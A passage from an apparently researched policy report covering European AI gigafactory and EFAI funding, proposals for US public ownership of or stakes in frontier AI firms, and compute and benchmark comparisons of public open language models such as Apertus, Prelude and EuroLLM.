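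| Second phase, per project | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Both phases, per project | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |

The totals follow from the number of projects:

first phase = (4 × €100 million) + (3 × €200 million) = €1 billion

second phase = (4 × €400 million) + (3 × €800 million) = €4 billion

Eighteen member states have agreed to add national money to the EU grants. If they matched the grants in full, the public total would be exactly €10 billion. This one-to-one ratio is an inference, but it fits both reports, and the €1 billion would then be the EU's contribution to the first phase. To qualify for the second phase, a smaller project must have three times the processing capacity of Europe's most powerful AI data centre, and a larger one four times. The budget therefore consists of about €1 billion that the EU is ready to spend, €4 billion that depends on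 results, about €5 billion that national governments would have to provide, and €20 billion that might come from investors.

This money is also separate from an earlier €10 billion for smaller "AI factories", which the EU attaches to its public supercomputers. Science|Business reported that commitment when the EU had announced only seven of those sites, and there are now 19. Anyone adding up European announcements could easily confuse the two programmes or count the same €10 billion twice.

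Public money would cover at most a third of the planned cost, and the gigafactories would not necessarily produce public models. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies could bid. Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's owner, planned separate bids after an attempt at a joint German bid failed. Companies as well as scientists would use the machines. If Mistral trained a commercial model in a gigafactory, Europe would have more sovereign AI but no additional public model. A university could benefit only if the operators had to reserve affordable computing time for it.

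Bids closed on 12 November. The EU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and construction could begin that year. The Commission wants the sites to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will by then use 25 times as much compute as they did at the time of the export order two years earlier.

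The chips will be American too. Export controls on chips are much better established in law than the control that Lutnick placed on Mythos, so Europe would reduce one dependence on US permission while increasing another. The dependence on chips is less urgent, because a delivered chip keeps working after a government stops further sales, as a downloaded model does. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access the same day. But a data centre that can't buy new chips falls behind within a few years.

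### The European Future AI Initiative

The gigafactories would supply computing power but no research staff. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched a laboratory that would have both, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), at a technology summit in Paris on 2 December. The official announcement from the French president's office, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a nonprofit that will practise open science.

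EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Its private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the American chip company AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The member states plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours of public computing time a year, also for five years. At the $2 an hour used in earlier examples, that time would be worth $200 million a year, or $1 billion (nearly €900 million) over five years. The public contribution would be slightly larger than the private one, but most of it would be computing time rather than money for salaries.

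EFAI is meant for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing power than university laboratories have. Its founders want it to go "beyond large language models". Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, mentions models of the physical world as one example. The founders also hope the laboratory will keep researchers in Europe and lead to new companies. Working on new kinds of model could take EFAI away from the scale-driven path, but its research agenda alone does not show that it will.

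The founders have launched the laboratory, but Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its expected start as the second quarter of 2027. The member states still need approval for the joint legal body they intend to use, and the Commission has promised to fast-track that approval. Because EFAI is a nonprofit, any model it trains should be differently governed. Whether the model is also public will depend on how much say the founding states have over the research, and on whether the companies paying €800 million receive comparable influence.

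#### How large the laboratory would be

The pledge of GPU-hours makes it possible to estimate EFAI's computing power. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

100,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 11,400 chips running all the time

If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a year of this computing time would provide:

100,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That speed is 40% of the H100's peak. At the more cautious 25% used for the 9-billion-parameter model, the result would be 0.9 × 10^26. The founders' pledge, as summarized in the announcement, is not tied to a type of chip, and newer chips could raise both figures considerably.

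| Computing power | Number of chips | EFAI's 11,400 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One planned gigafactory | At least 100,000 | At most 11% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 0.7% |
| SpaceXAI's Memphis data centre, November 2026 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 0.8% |

The last two shares assume that EFAI's chips are about as fast as an H100. Newer chips would make the shares higher, but OpenAI has also expanded since the date of the estimate.

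If EFAI ran no experiments and put every chip into one model for a whole year, it would use about a ninth of the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP that Nesov estimates for the leading model of 2026. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing budget for final training runs in 2024. With the same share, EFAI's final runs would use about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, roughly 1% of Nesov's figure. By 2027, when the laboratory is due to open, the leading models will probably use even more computing.

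Still, 100 million GPU-hours is a lot by the standards of public research. It is enough for more than 160 final training runs of the 9-billion-parameter model every year. Researchers could test a new method at several model sizes and repeat failed experiments, which few university groups have the compute to do. This would suit a laboratory looking for new methods much better than one trying to build a European equivalent of Claude.

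Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the network design behind today's language models, did want to build such an equivalent. A week after the export order, he said that he and a team could build a European AI with €50 billion. *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026) reports that part of the money would pay for data centres that were available quickly. Uszkoreit had an interest in asking for a large sum, but €50 billion is close to what OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026 alone. EFAI's starting budget is about a fiftieth of the sum he named.

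The 100 million hours of computing time, which are so far only planned, may not be a move away from the frontier firms either. If member states provide the hours on supercomputers they already own, other European scientists will have fewer hours and the public sector will have no more than before. Public capacity would grow only if the states bought new machines or used hours that would otherwise go to waste.

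### Did the order cause Europe's commitments?

The largest announcements after 12 June all had earlier versions.

| Announcement after the order | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Call for seven gigafactories, July 2026 | Plan for four gigafactories, February 2025 |
| Contract for the LUMI-AI supercomputer, August 2026 | Call for bids, May 2025 |
| EFAI, December 2026 | Plan for a nonprofit "European Frontier AI Initiative", due to launch in early 2026 |

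Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion gigafactory fund in Paris in February 2025, according to IDPC's *European Union launches InvestAI* (2025). EOC's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* gives about 100,000 chips for each of the four original sites, and that size has hardly changed. The number of sites later rose to seven, but the export order came only in the last seven weeks of the 17 months between the February announcement and the July call. Before that call, 18 governments had to agree to buy jointly and officials had to write detailed conditions for bidders, and they can't have started all that work in mid-June.

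LUMI-AI is an even clearer case of a project that began before the order. *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (Hart, 2026) reports that the EU signed the contract on 31 August 2026, more than a year after it asked for bids. The machine, in Finland, should have ten times the AI computing capacity of its predecessor. Counting every European contract signed after the order as a response to it would include LUMI-AI, which would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway.

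EFAI is probably an earlier project under a new name, since the two have so much in common. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a public-private nonprofit that would pool money and computing power for frontier research. CFG is a think tank that supported the plan and offered to help carry it out. Europeans had discussed the general idea even earlier, often as a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European countries run together.

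Other programmes were also under way before the June 2026 order, so they could not have been responses to it. In Berlin in November 2025, France and Germany presented initiatives on frontier AI and other technologies, alongside €12 billion in promised private investment, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. In May 2026 the German innovation agency SPRIND was inviting applications to a competition intended to create three frontier AI laboratories in Europe.

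#### What the order may have added

European officials used the order to argue for their plans. Regnier said that it "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", and Virkkunen called it "another wake-up call". The words "further" and "another" indicate that they were adding an example to a case they were already making. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, wanted Europe to "build our own frontier AI". Her support matters because she was among the members friendliest to the technology industry.

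The best evidence for a new commitment is the growth of EFAI, from two governments and the Commission in the earlier plan to seven governments at the laboratory's founding. The order may have helped persuade Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland that they could not rely on access to American models. However, the founders of the earlier plan had already invited other member states to join, and some would probably have accepted without the order.

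The claim that the order sped things up is harder to support. France and Germany had wanted to launch their laboratory by the end of March 2026, so the project was more than two months late when Lutnick sent his letter. The Paris launch came about six months after that. The order might still have led to the launch by rescuing a stalled project, but the dates alone can't show whether it did or whether negotiations between the governments took their usual time.

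European leaders already feared that foreign suppliers could use technology against them, because President Trump had attacked the EU's technology rules and China had restricted supplies of critical minerals. Governments elsewhere had similar plans. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. He argues that the order strengthened a push for sovereign AI that was already under way.

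The June 2026 export order probably strengthened political support for Europe's existing plans and may have brought more countries into EFAI, but none of the large commitments began with it. Presenting the gigafactories or LUMI-AI as a response to the order can fairly be called relabelling. That term fits EFAI less well, because its launch attached €800 million and a specific amount of computing time to what had been a general promise to build a well-funded laboratory.

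Kerry was acting commerce secretary during an earlier shock, in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance of internet traffic. Europeans looked for alternatives to American technology, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a "European internet". The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Yet in June 2026 the Commission was still announcing plans to reduce Europe's reliance on American cloud companies.

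## Financial failure and proposals for public ownership

The export order took two models away from their users, but Anthropic stayed financially healthy. If a frontier firm ran out of money instead, another organization would need to take over its models, staff and contracts, and a public body might be able to do so. In August 2026 Schneier and Sanders argued that the US government should do this if OpenAI and Anthropic failed.

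### The argument for national laboratories

Their argument begins with the short life of frontier models. A developer has only months to earn back what each one cost:

profit needed per month = development cost ÷ months before replacement

A model that cost $5 billion to develop and stayed competitive for ten months would have to earn $500 million a month above its running costs to break even. If rivals caught up after five months, it would have to earn $1 billion a month above those costs.

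Competition also keeps prices down. Business customers are learning to use fewer tokens, the best models are nearly interchangeable, and free open-weight models are only a few months behind. Schneier and Sanders therefore doubt that the frontier firms can make a lasting profit, even leaving aside the cost of training.

They accept that both firms have talented researchers and products that many people would miss. But a useful organisation can still be a bad investment. If investors decided that the firms would never produce a growing return, they would withdraw their money and the firms would collapse.

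At that point the state would divide each company in two. The research and product teams would become national laboratories under the supervision of Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. The computing operations would become utilities, like water and electricity, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. Schneier and Sanders also consider making OpenAI a pure nonprofit again, or moving both firms into universities, but they prefer public agencies.

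Schneier and Sanders expect public laboratories to train on properly licensed data, take no advertising money and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence. The laboratories would also cooperate, whereas the companies now compete with ever larger training runs. Officials would limit training according to its cost and public benefit, but Schneier and Sanders do not explain how officials would measure that benefit.

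The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks because customers subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude rather than to one version of the model, so they can stay when a new version arrives. Much of the research behind one model also helps with the next. A short model life causes a firm to fail only if the firm can't earn or raise enough money to keep paying for replacements.

### How close the firms are to failing

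In April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users. According to Quartz (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. OpenAI had signed about $600 billion of such commitments in 2025 alone. It called the report "prime clickbait". But shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent computing power to OpenAI, fell by more than 7%, and shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell by 10%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*.

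OpenAI's later results were mixed. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, spending about $2.10 for every dollar it earned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, but a year's revenue at that rate would only about cover what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

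Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It owes suppliers $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September, about 50% more than its annualised revenue in May. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, though much more slowly than it did in the first five months of the year.

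| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion (November 2026) | $47 billion (May 2026) |
| Private valuation | $852 billion (March 2026) | $965 billion (May 2026) |
| Long-term commitments | About $600 billion | About $900 billion |
| Share offering | Confidential draft filed in June | Completed in November |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $30, the developer can count either the full $100 or the $70 it receives as revenue. Anthropic counts the full amount. Press reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that someone had adjusted that figure upwards to match Anthropic's method.

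Investors were still willing to pay for growth in 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Anthropic completed its public share sale three months after Schneier and Sanders published their warning. OpenAI is further from listing. Ynet's *Cracks in the AI empire* reports that in April Friar had reservations about listing by the end of the year and warned that the company did not yet meet public-company reporting standards.

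Nvidia's sales are also strong, but they are weaker evidence against a collapse. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Schneier and Sanders had cited its falling share price in August as a bad sign, but its sales did not fall. However, Nvidia's revenue is a cost to the companies that build and run AI. Record chip sales show that buyers expect AI to be profitable, and sales would also be high just before a crash.

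None of these figures shows a firm about to collapse. OpenAI is probably more exposed because it depends on new funding. At its third-quarter rate, it would lose nearly $44 billion a year, so raising as much as Anthropic did in May would cover those losses for about a year and a half. If investors refused to provide new funding, OpenAI would have to cut spending sharply, renegotiate its computing contracts or file for bankruptcy.

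### Who would get the assets

In the United States a large company in financial trouble usually files under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code. A court protects it from its creditors while it reorganises or sells its assets. The law sets the order in which the proceeds go out:

1. Secured lenders, from the particular assets that the company pledged to them.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy, then some unpaid wages and taxes.
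3. Unsecured creditors, such as suppliers with unpaid bills.
4. Shareholders.

Suppose a failed AI firm's assets sell for $100 billion (all figures here are invented). After the firm pays $40 billion to secured lenders and $5 billion in bankruptcy costs, wages and taxes, $55 billion is left for unsecured creditors. If they are owed $200 billion, they get 27.5 cents on the dollar and shareholders get nothing.

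Computing contracts would probably make up much of the unsecured debt. With the court's approval, a bankrupt company can abandon contracts it no longer wants, and the supplier then joins the unsecured creditors with a claim for its losses. This would make a public takeover much cheaper. A government that bought OpenAI before it went bankrupt would inherit the $600 billion of commitments, while one that bought the assets out of bankruptcy could leave most of them behind. The government would still need computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and the sale would include very few.

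#### The position of the cloud companies

Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier to it, and Amazon has the same two roles at Anthropic. If OpenAI or Anthropic went bankrupt, the shares Microsoft or Amazon held in it would probably be worthless, but Microsoft or Amazon would also be a major creditor and would keep the chips. A judge can lower the priority of an investor's claims if the investor has treated other creditors unfairly, but owning shares in a customer is not enough to justify this.

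Creditors have an advantage when they bid for the assets. If a cloud company held half of the unsecured claims in the example, it would get back half of every extra dollar it bid, while a government would pay the full dollar.

Microsoft might not need to win the auction to keep using OpenAI's models. Under OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, it kept the right to use the company's models and products until 2032, and US bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep such rights. If a government bought OpenAI's weights, Microsoft could therefore still sell a service based on them.

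#### A rival or the state

A company would have an advantage over the state in buying a failed AI developer, because the government would first need Congress to provide the money. The delay would matter because the model weights lose value within months and the staff can leave at any time. Bankruptcy courts can act very quickly when a business is losing value. In September 2008 a judge approved the sale of Lehman Brothers' North American business to Barclays five days after Lehman filed.

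| | Sale to a rival | Public takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | The buyer's cash or its claims as a creditor | Congress |
| Likely time | Days to months | Months, unless Congress has already approved the money |
| Computing power | The buyer may own it | The state would have to rent or buy it |
| Staff | Company pay and shares | Public-sector pay |
| Use of the weights | A commercial product, or none if the buyer prefers its own | A public service, possibly with open weights |

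One reader of Schneier's blog expected the usual outcome: "If the companies fail, someone will buy the pieces." Competition authorities might block a sale to Google or Microsoft, but they are more lenient when the business would otherwise close.

The US government has taken control of a bankrupt company's assets before. General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and within six weeks a new company, about 61% owned by the US Treasury, had bought the parts worth keeping and left many of the old debts behind. But no private buyer was ready to finance the carmaker, and the Treasury could use emergency money that Congress had approved the previous autumn. The Treasury stayed out of daily decisions, and General Motors went on making cars in much the same way. The Treasury sold its last shares in 2013, having recovered about $39 billion of the roughly $50 billion it had spent.

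The state's chances of buying a failed laboratory would depend on how widespread the failure was. If only OpenAI failed, several rich companies would want its researchers and customers. In a general crash, private buyers would have less cash and the government would be under pressure to act. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* argues that a public bailout of the industry should mean public ownership, to avoid repeating the mistakes of 2008. According to the magazine, AI stocks make up about 45% of the value of the S&P 500. A crash in those stocks would also reduce tax revenue just as Congress was deciding whether to buy a laboratory.

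### Shares without a takeover

The proposals that got furthest in Washington in 2026 concerned thriving firms. They would give the government shares, with voting rights at most, but not the full control of a takeover.

The Trump administration already owned shares in more than 20 companies, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. In May 2026 it announced $2 billion of investments in nine quantum computing companies, according to *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026).

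#### The stock tax

On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in new shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half the company. The company would pay no cash, but every existing owner's percentage would halve.

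The tax would cover chips, large data centres and robotics as well as models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. A company such as Amazon apparently could not own both an online shop and shares in Anthropic.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as the votes allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block most shareholder decisions but could not pass any alone. Its directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

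The bill would be difficult to apply to Anthropic. It would give the government half of every class of share, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors through a class with only one share. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second share of that class to the government. The trust and the commission would then have to agree on those four directors, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

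The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Its *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes an annual payment of 5%, or $350 billion, slightly more than $1,000 for each American. But AI companies do not typically pay dividends, as Avi-Yonah points out, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Under the bill, payments shall not require such sales, but the bill provides no other source of money.

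The fund would be little help in the collapse that Schneier and Sanders describe. Because the fund holds shares, the government would be paid last in a bankruptcy, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue an insolvent company.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee the day it was introduced. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor and no later action. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though a senator could reintroduce it.

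#### Trump's talks and OpenAI's 5%

President Trump liked the general idea. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, publicly opposed the senator's version (Ma 2026).

OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April policy paper. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described press reports that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give 5% of its shares to public funds. At OpenAI's March valuation, its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion. Altman presents the gift as a way to share the gains from AI. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby) mentions winning Trump's favour and securing government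 contracts as other possible motives.

Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Press coverage of the talks faded after July without news of a deal. The government would also need a way to hold donated shares. Trump ordered planning for a federal wealth fund in February 2025, but no such fund exists, and an executive order can't create one, according to an analyst quoted by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

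| Proposal | Government's share | Control | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's bill | 50% | Votes and directors | In committee since June 2026 |
| Trump's partnerships | Not announced | Not announced | Talks in mid-2026, no deal announced |
| OpenAI's idea | About 5% | Probably none | Reported in July 2026, no deal announced |

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose research inspired the bill, expect a voluntary deal to bring money without influence. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they predict non-voting shares or a contractual claim on revenue, which a later administration could cancel. They prefer their own plan, but their prediction is plausible because a company giving away shares has little reason to include voting rights.

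#### Why ownership may not change development

Owning shares in an AI company would give the government a financial reason to help it grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Growth at frontier firms has so far meant more computing power, so the government would have an interest in the scale-driven path.

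Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, based their main criticism of the senator's plan on Norway's experience, two months before they proposed nationalisation. They argue that Norway's wealth fund has not steered the oil companies it partly owns towards greener policies, and that dependence on oil money has instead held back the government's own climate action. They would prefer to raise money through taxes on data centres' energy or on AI tokens, and to influence development separately through a public option, a publicly run model that private companies would have to match or beat to win customers.

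The bill addresses part of this criticism. The commission would have to promote safety and fair competition, and its directors could act against the company's financial interests. But the commission would also have to protect the companies' "financial solvency", and millions of voters would come to expect an annual payment that depended on the share price. A commissioner who tried to halt an expensive training run would put that payment at risk.

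The tax could also slow the scale-driven path by making it harder to raise money. Suppose the government and private owners each hold 50 shares, and the company sells 10 new ones to investors. It would then have to give the government another 10. The original private owners' stake would fall from 50% to 41.7%, compared with 45.5% if the sale were untaxed. The same rule would apply to shares issued to staff, so owners would lose more of the company each time it sold shares to buy chips or paid researchers in stock.

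The government could use two stronger tools without owning half of a company. One, which Avi-Yonah favours, is a "golden share", a special share that lets its holder control major decisions. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025. The government could use a golden share to stop a company from training a particular model, but not to make it build a different one. The other tool is public-utility regulation, in which officials control prices and supervise the business continuously.

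### Compensation and pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that seizing half of a company's stock is plainly a taking, even if Congress calls it a tax. Otherwise, he writes, the government could take someone's house and call that a tax too.

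Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes need not be in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The case supports payment in kind, but shares, unlike oyster shells, carry voting rights, and the bill is partly meant to gain control of the companies. A court could accept the form of the tax and still find that taking half of each company goes too far.

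Buying a failed firm's assets in bankruptcy largely avoids disputes over compensation, because the purchase price compensates the creditors. Nationalising a firm while its shares still had value would be much harder to defend without paying the shareholders. The method of acquisition also affects whether the state could release the models openly. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, warns that forcing developers to publish trade secrets could violate the US Constitution. A state that had bought the weights could publish them, but one that owned only a few shares might have to pay compensation if it ordered their release.

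Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave. They expect few private laboratories to be paying much more by then. That is plausible after a general crash, but if OpenAI failed alone, Google and Anthropic could hire its best researchers before the new agency opened. The agency would then have OpenAI's model weights but few staff who knew how to improve them. Using contractors might reduce this problem. Schneier and Sanders compare their proposal to the national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17. Researchers there are not civil servants, so the contractors can pay them more than civil-service rates. Hiring enough researchers would still be difficult.

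### Political control

A government with shares in AI companies would also regulate them, buy from them and investigate them. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, fear that regulators would hesitate to enforce rules that lowered the value of the public's shares, and that government buyers would favour companies the government partly owned. They work for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most state ownership, but the conflict of interest they describe is real. A government that owned an AI developer outright would also have a reason to hinder competitors, because its developer would lose out if customers could choose among several private models.

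The senator's bill forbids the commission from coordinating rival companies. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since the commission's directors would sit on every board with the same instructions. A full takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic would create a similar problem, though Schneier and Sanders see cooperation between the two companies as an advantage because it would avoid duplicate training runs.

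Political control of the models is a more serious objection. Federal ownership would give the government a stake in companies that "increasingly shape what Americans ask, read, write, and believe", in the words of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre. A president could press a national laboratory to change how its model answered questions about an election, a war or the president's own record. Users would find it hard to notice small changes in training. Somin asks the plan's progressive supporters whether they would want Trump to have that power, and warns them not to create powers they wouldn't trust their opponents with.

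The bill gives its commission only limited protection from such pressure. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, no more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. But the Senate majority leader would write the candidate lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House the lists for the other three, so a party that controlled both chambers would write the lists for all seven seats. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss officials.

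Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight and want the public models "aligned to democratic values", which leaves open who would decide what those values require. The Pentagon dispute is the strongest evidence against relying on oversight alone. Anthropic could refuse officials' demands and go to court because it was private, whereas the director of a federal laboratory who refused the same demands could lose the job.

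Neither proposal would create the government monopoly that Somin also warns about. The August plan would leave Google, Meta and other private developers in business, and the public option from the June essay would be one model among many. People who distrusted the national model could use another. Publishing its weights would also let a university or newspaper keep an earlier copy and compare its answers with those of the current version. But most people would use the version hosted by the government, which officials could still change.

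## What public and academic models can do

Governments can build models without taking over a company. About 50 government language-model projects exist outside the United States and China, and 43 of them have released their models openly or announced that they will, though an announcement can come long before a usable model. The best documented are Swiss and European. The Allen Institute, Stanford University and Singapore's national AI programme have also released models that other researchers can build on.

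### The models and their training

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, the team continued training the old weights instead of starting again. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra training at 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, about an eighth of the larger model's total. This training also taught both models to take in images and sound, though they still answer only in text. Software converts each picture or recording into tokens, which the model learns to predict the same way it predicts words.

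OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres, published its first model, Prelude, on 3 December 2026, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026). Prelude is a base model, and the consortium expects to release a conversational version within weeks. The consortium has also started on a 32-billion-parameter model, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* project page.

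EuroLLM-22B comes from a separate group of universities and companies, including the University of Lisbon's engineering school, the University of Edinburgh and the translation company Unbabel. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 and Stanford's Marin are American and work mainly in English. AI Singapore builds SEA-LION mostly by adapting other organisations' models, including Apertus, to the languages of Southeast Asia.

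The compute figures below use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Training tokens | Machine | Training compute (FLOP) | Languages | What the developer released | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 17 trillion | Alps, Switzerland | 7.1 × 10^24 | Over 1,000 | Weights, data, code | Swiss public institutions |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 19 trillion | Alps, Switzerland | 9.1 × 10^23 | Over 1,000 | Weights, data, code | Swiss public institutions |
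| Prelude 9B | 10 trillion | Leonardo, Italy | 5.5 × 10^23 | 36 | Weights, code, logs, most of the data | EU and other co-funders |
| EuroLLM-22B | 4 trillion | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 5.4 × 10^23 | 35 | Weights, code, web and instruction data | EU, Portugal |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | About 6 trillion | Nvidia H100 chips | 1.2 × 10^24 | Mainly English | Weights, data, code | Donors, US government, Nvidia |
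| Marin 8B | 12.7 trillion | Google's own AI chips | 6.1 × 10^23 | Mainly English | Weights, data, code, logs | Google donated computing time |
| SEA-LION | Varies with the model adapted | Varies | Mostly spent by the original developer | Southeast Asian languages, English | Weights | Singapore's government |

Apertus 70B is the largest of these, with 13 times the training compute of Prelude. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for a 9-billion-parameter model, its final training would cost about $16 million. Nesov estimates that the leading model of 2026 took about 180 times as much computation as Apertus.

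Prelude and EuroLLM-22B took almost the same amount of compute to train, but EuroLLM has two and a half times as many parameters, and Prelude was trained on two and a half times as much text. With its original constants, DeepMind's scaling formula gives the part of the prediction error that training can remove as 0.24 for EuroLLM and 0.26 for Prelude, so EuroLLM should be slightly better if the data are equally good. But Prelude needs only about 40% as much computation to answer a query, which matters more to a town hall or school that has to run the model itself.

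These developers also use a lot of work from companies. Prelude closely follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes 1.7 million synthetic mathematics examples made with Qwen models, and instruction data in which models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta wrote many of the answers. A public developer that publishes all of its own data can therefore still depend on companies that keep their data secret.

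### Results on shared tests

EuroLLM's developers ran their models and 12 from other organisations through the same tests. Three language models marked each answer against the correct one, and the developers averaged the verdicts. For translation, they used a program that rates each result against a human translator's version. They did not let any model reason at length before answering, which disadvantages those with a reasoning mode.

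| Model | Access | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Translation, EU languages (WMT24++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Fully open | 41.9 | 21.4 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 76.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | Fully open | 50.8 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 83.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Fully open | 66.5 | 36.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 74.3 |
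| Mistral 3.2 24B | Open-weight | 67.4 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 66.6 | 47.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B | Open-weight | 74.1 | 54.7 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 70.4 | 46.6 | 74.6 | 71.1 | 82.2 |

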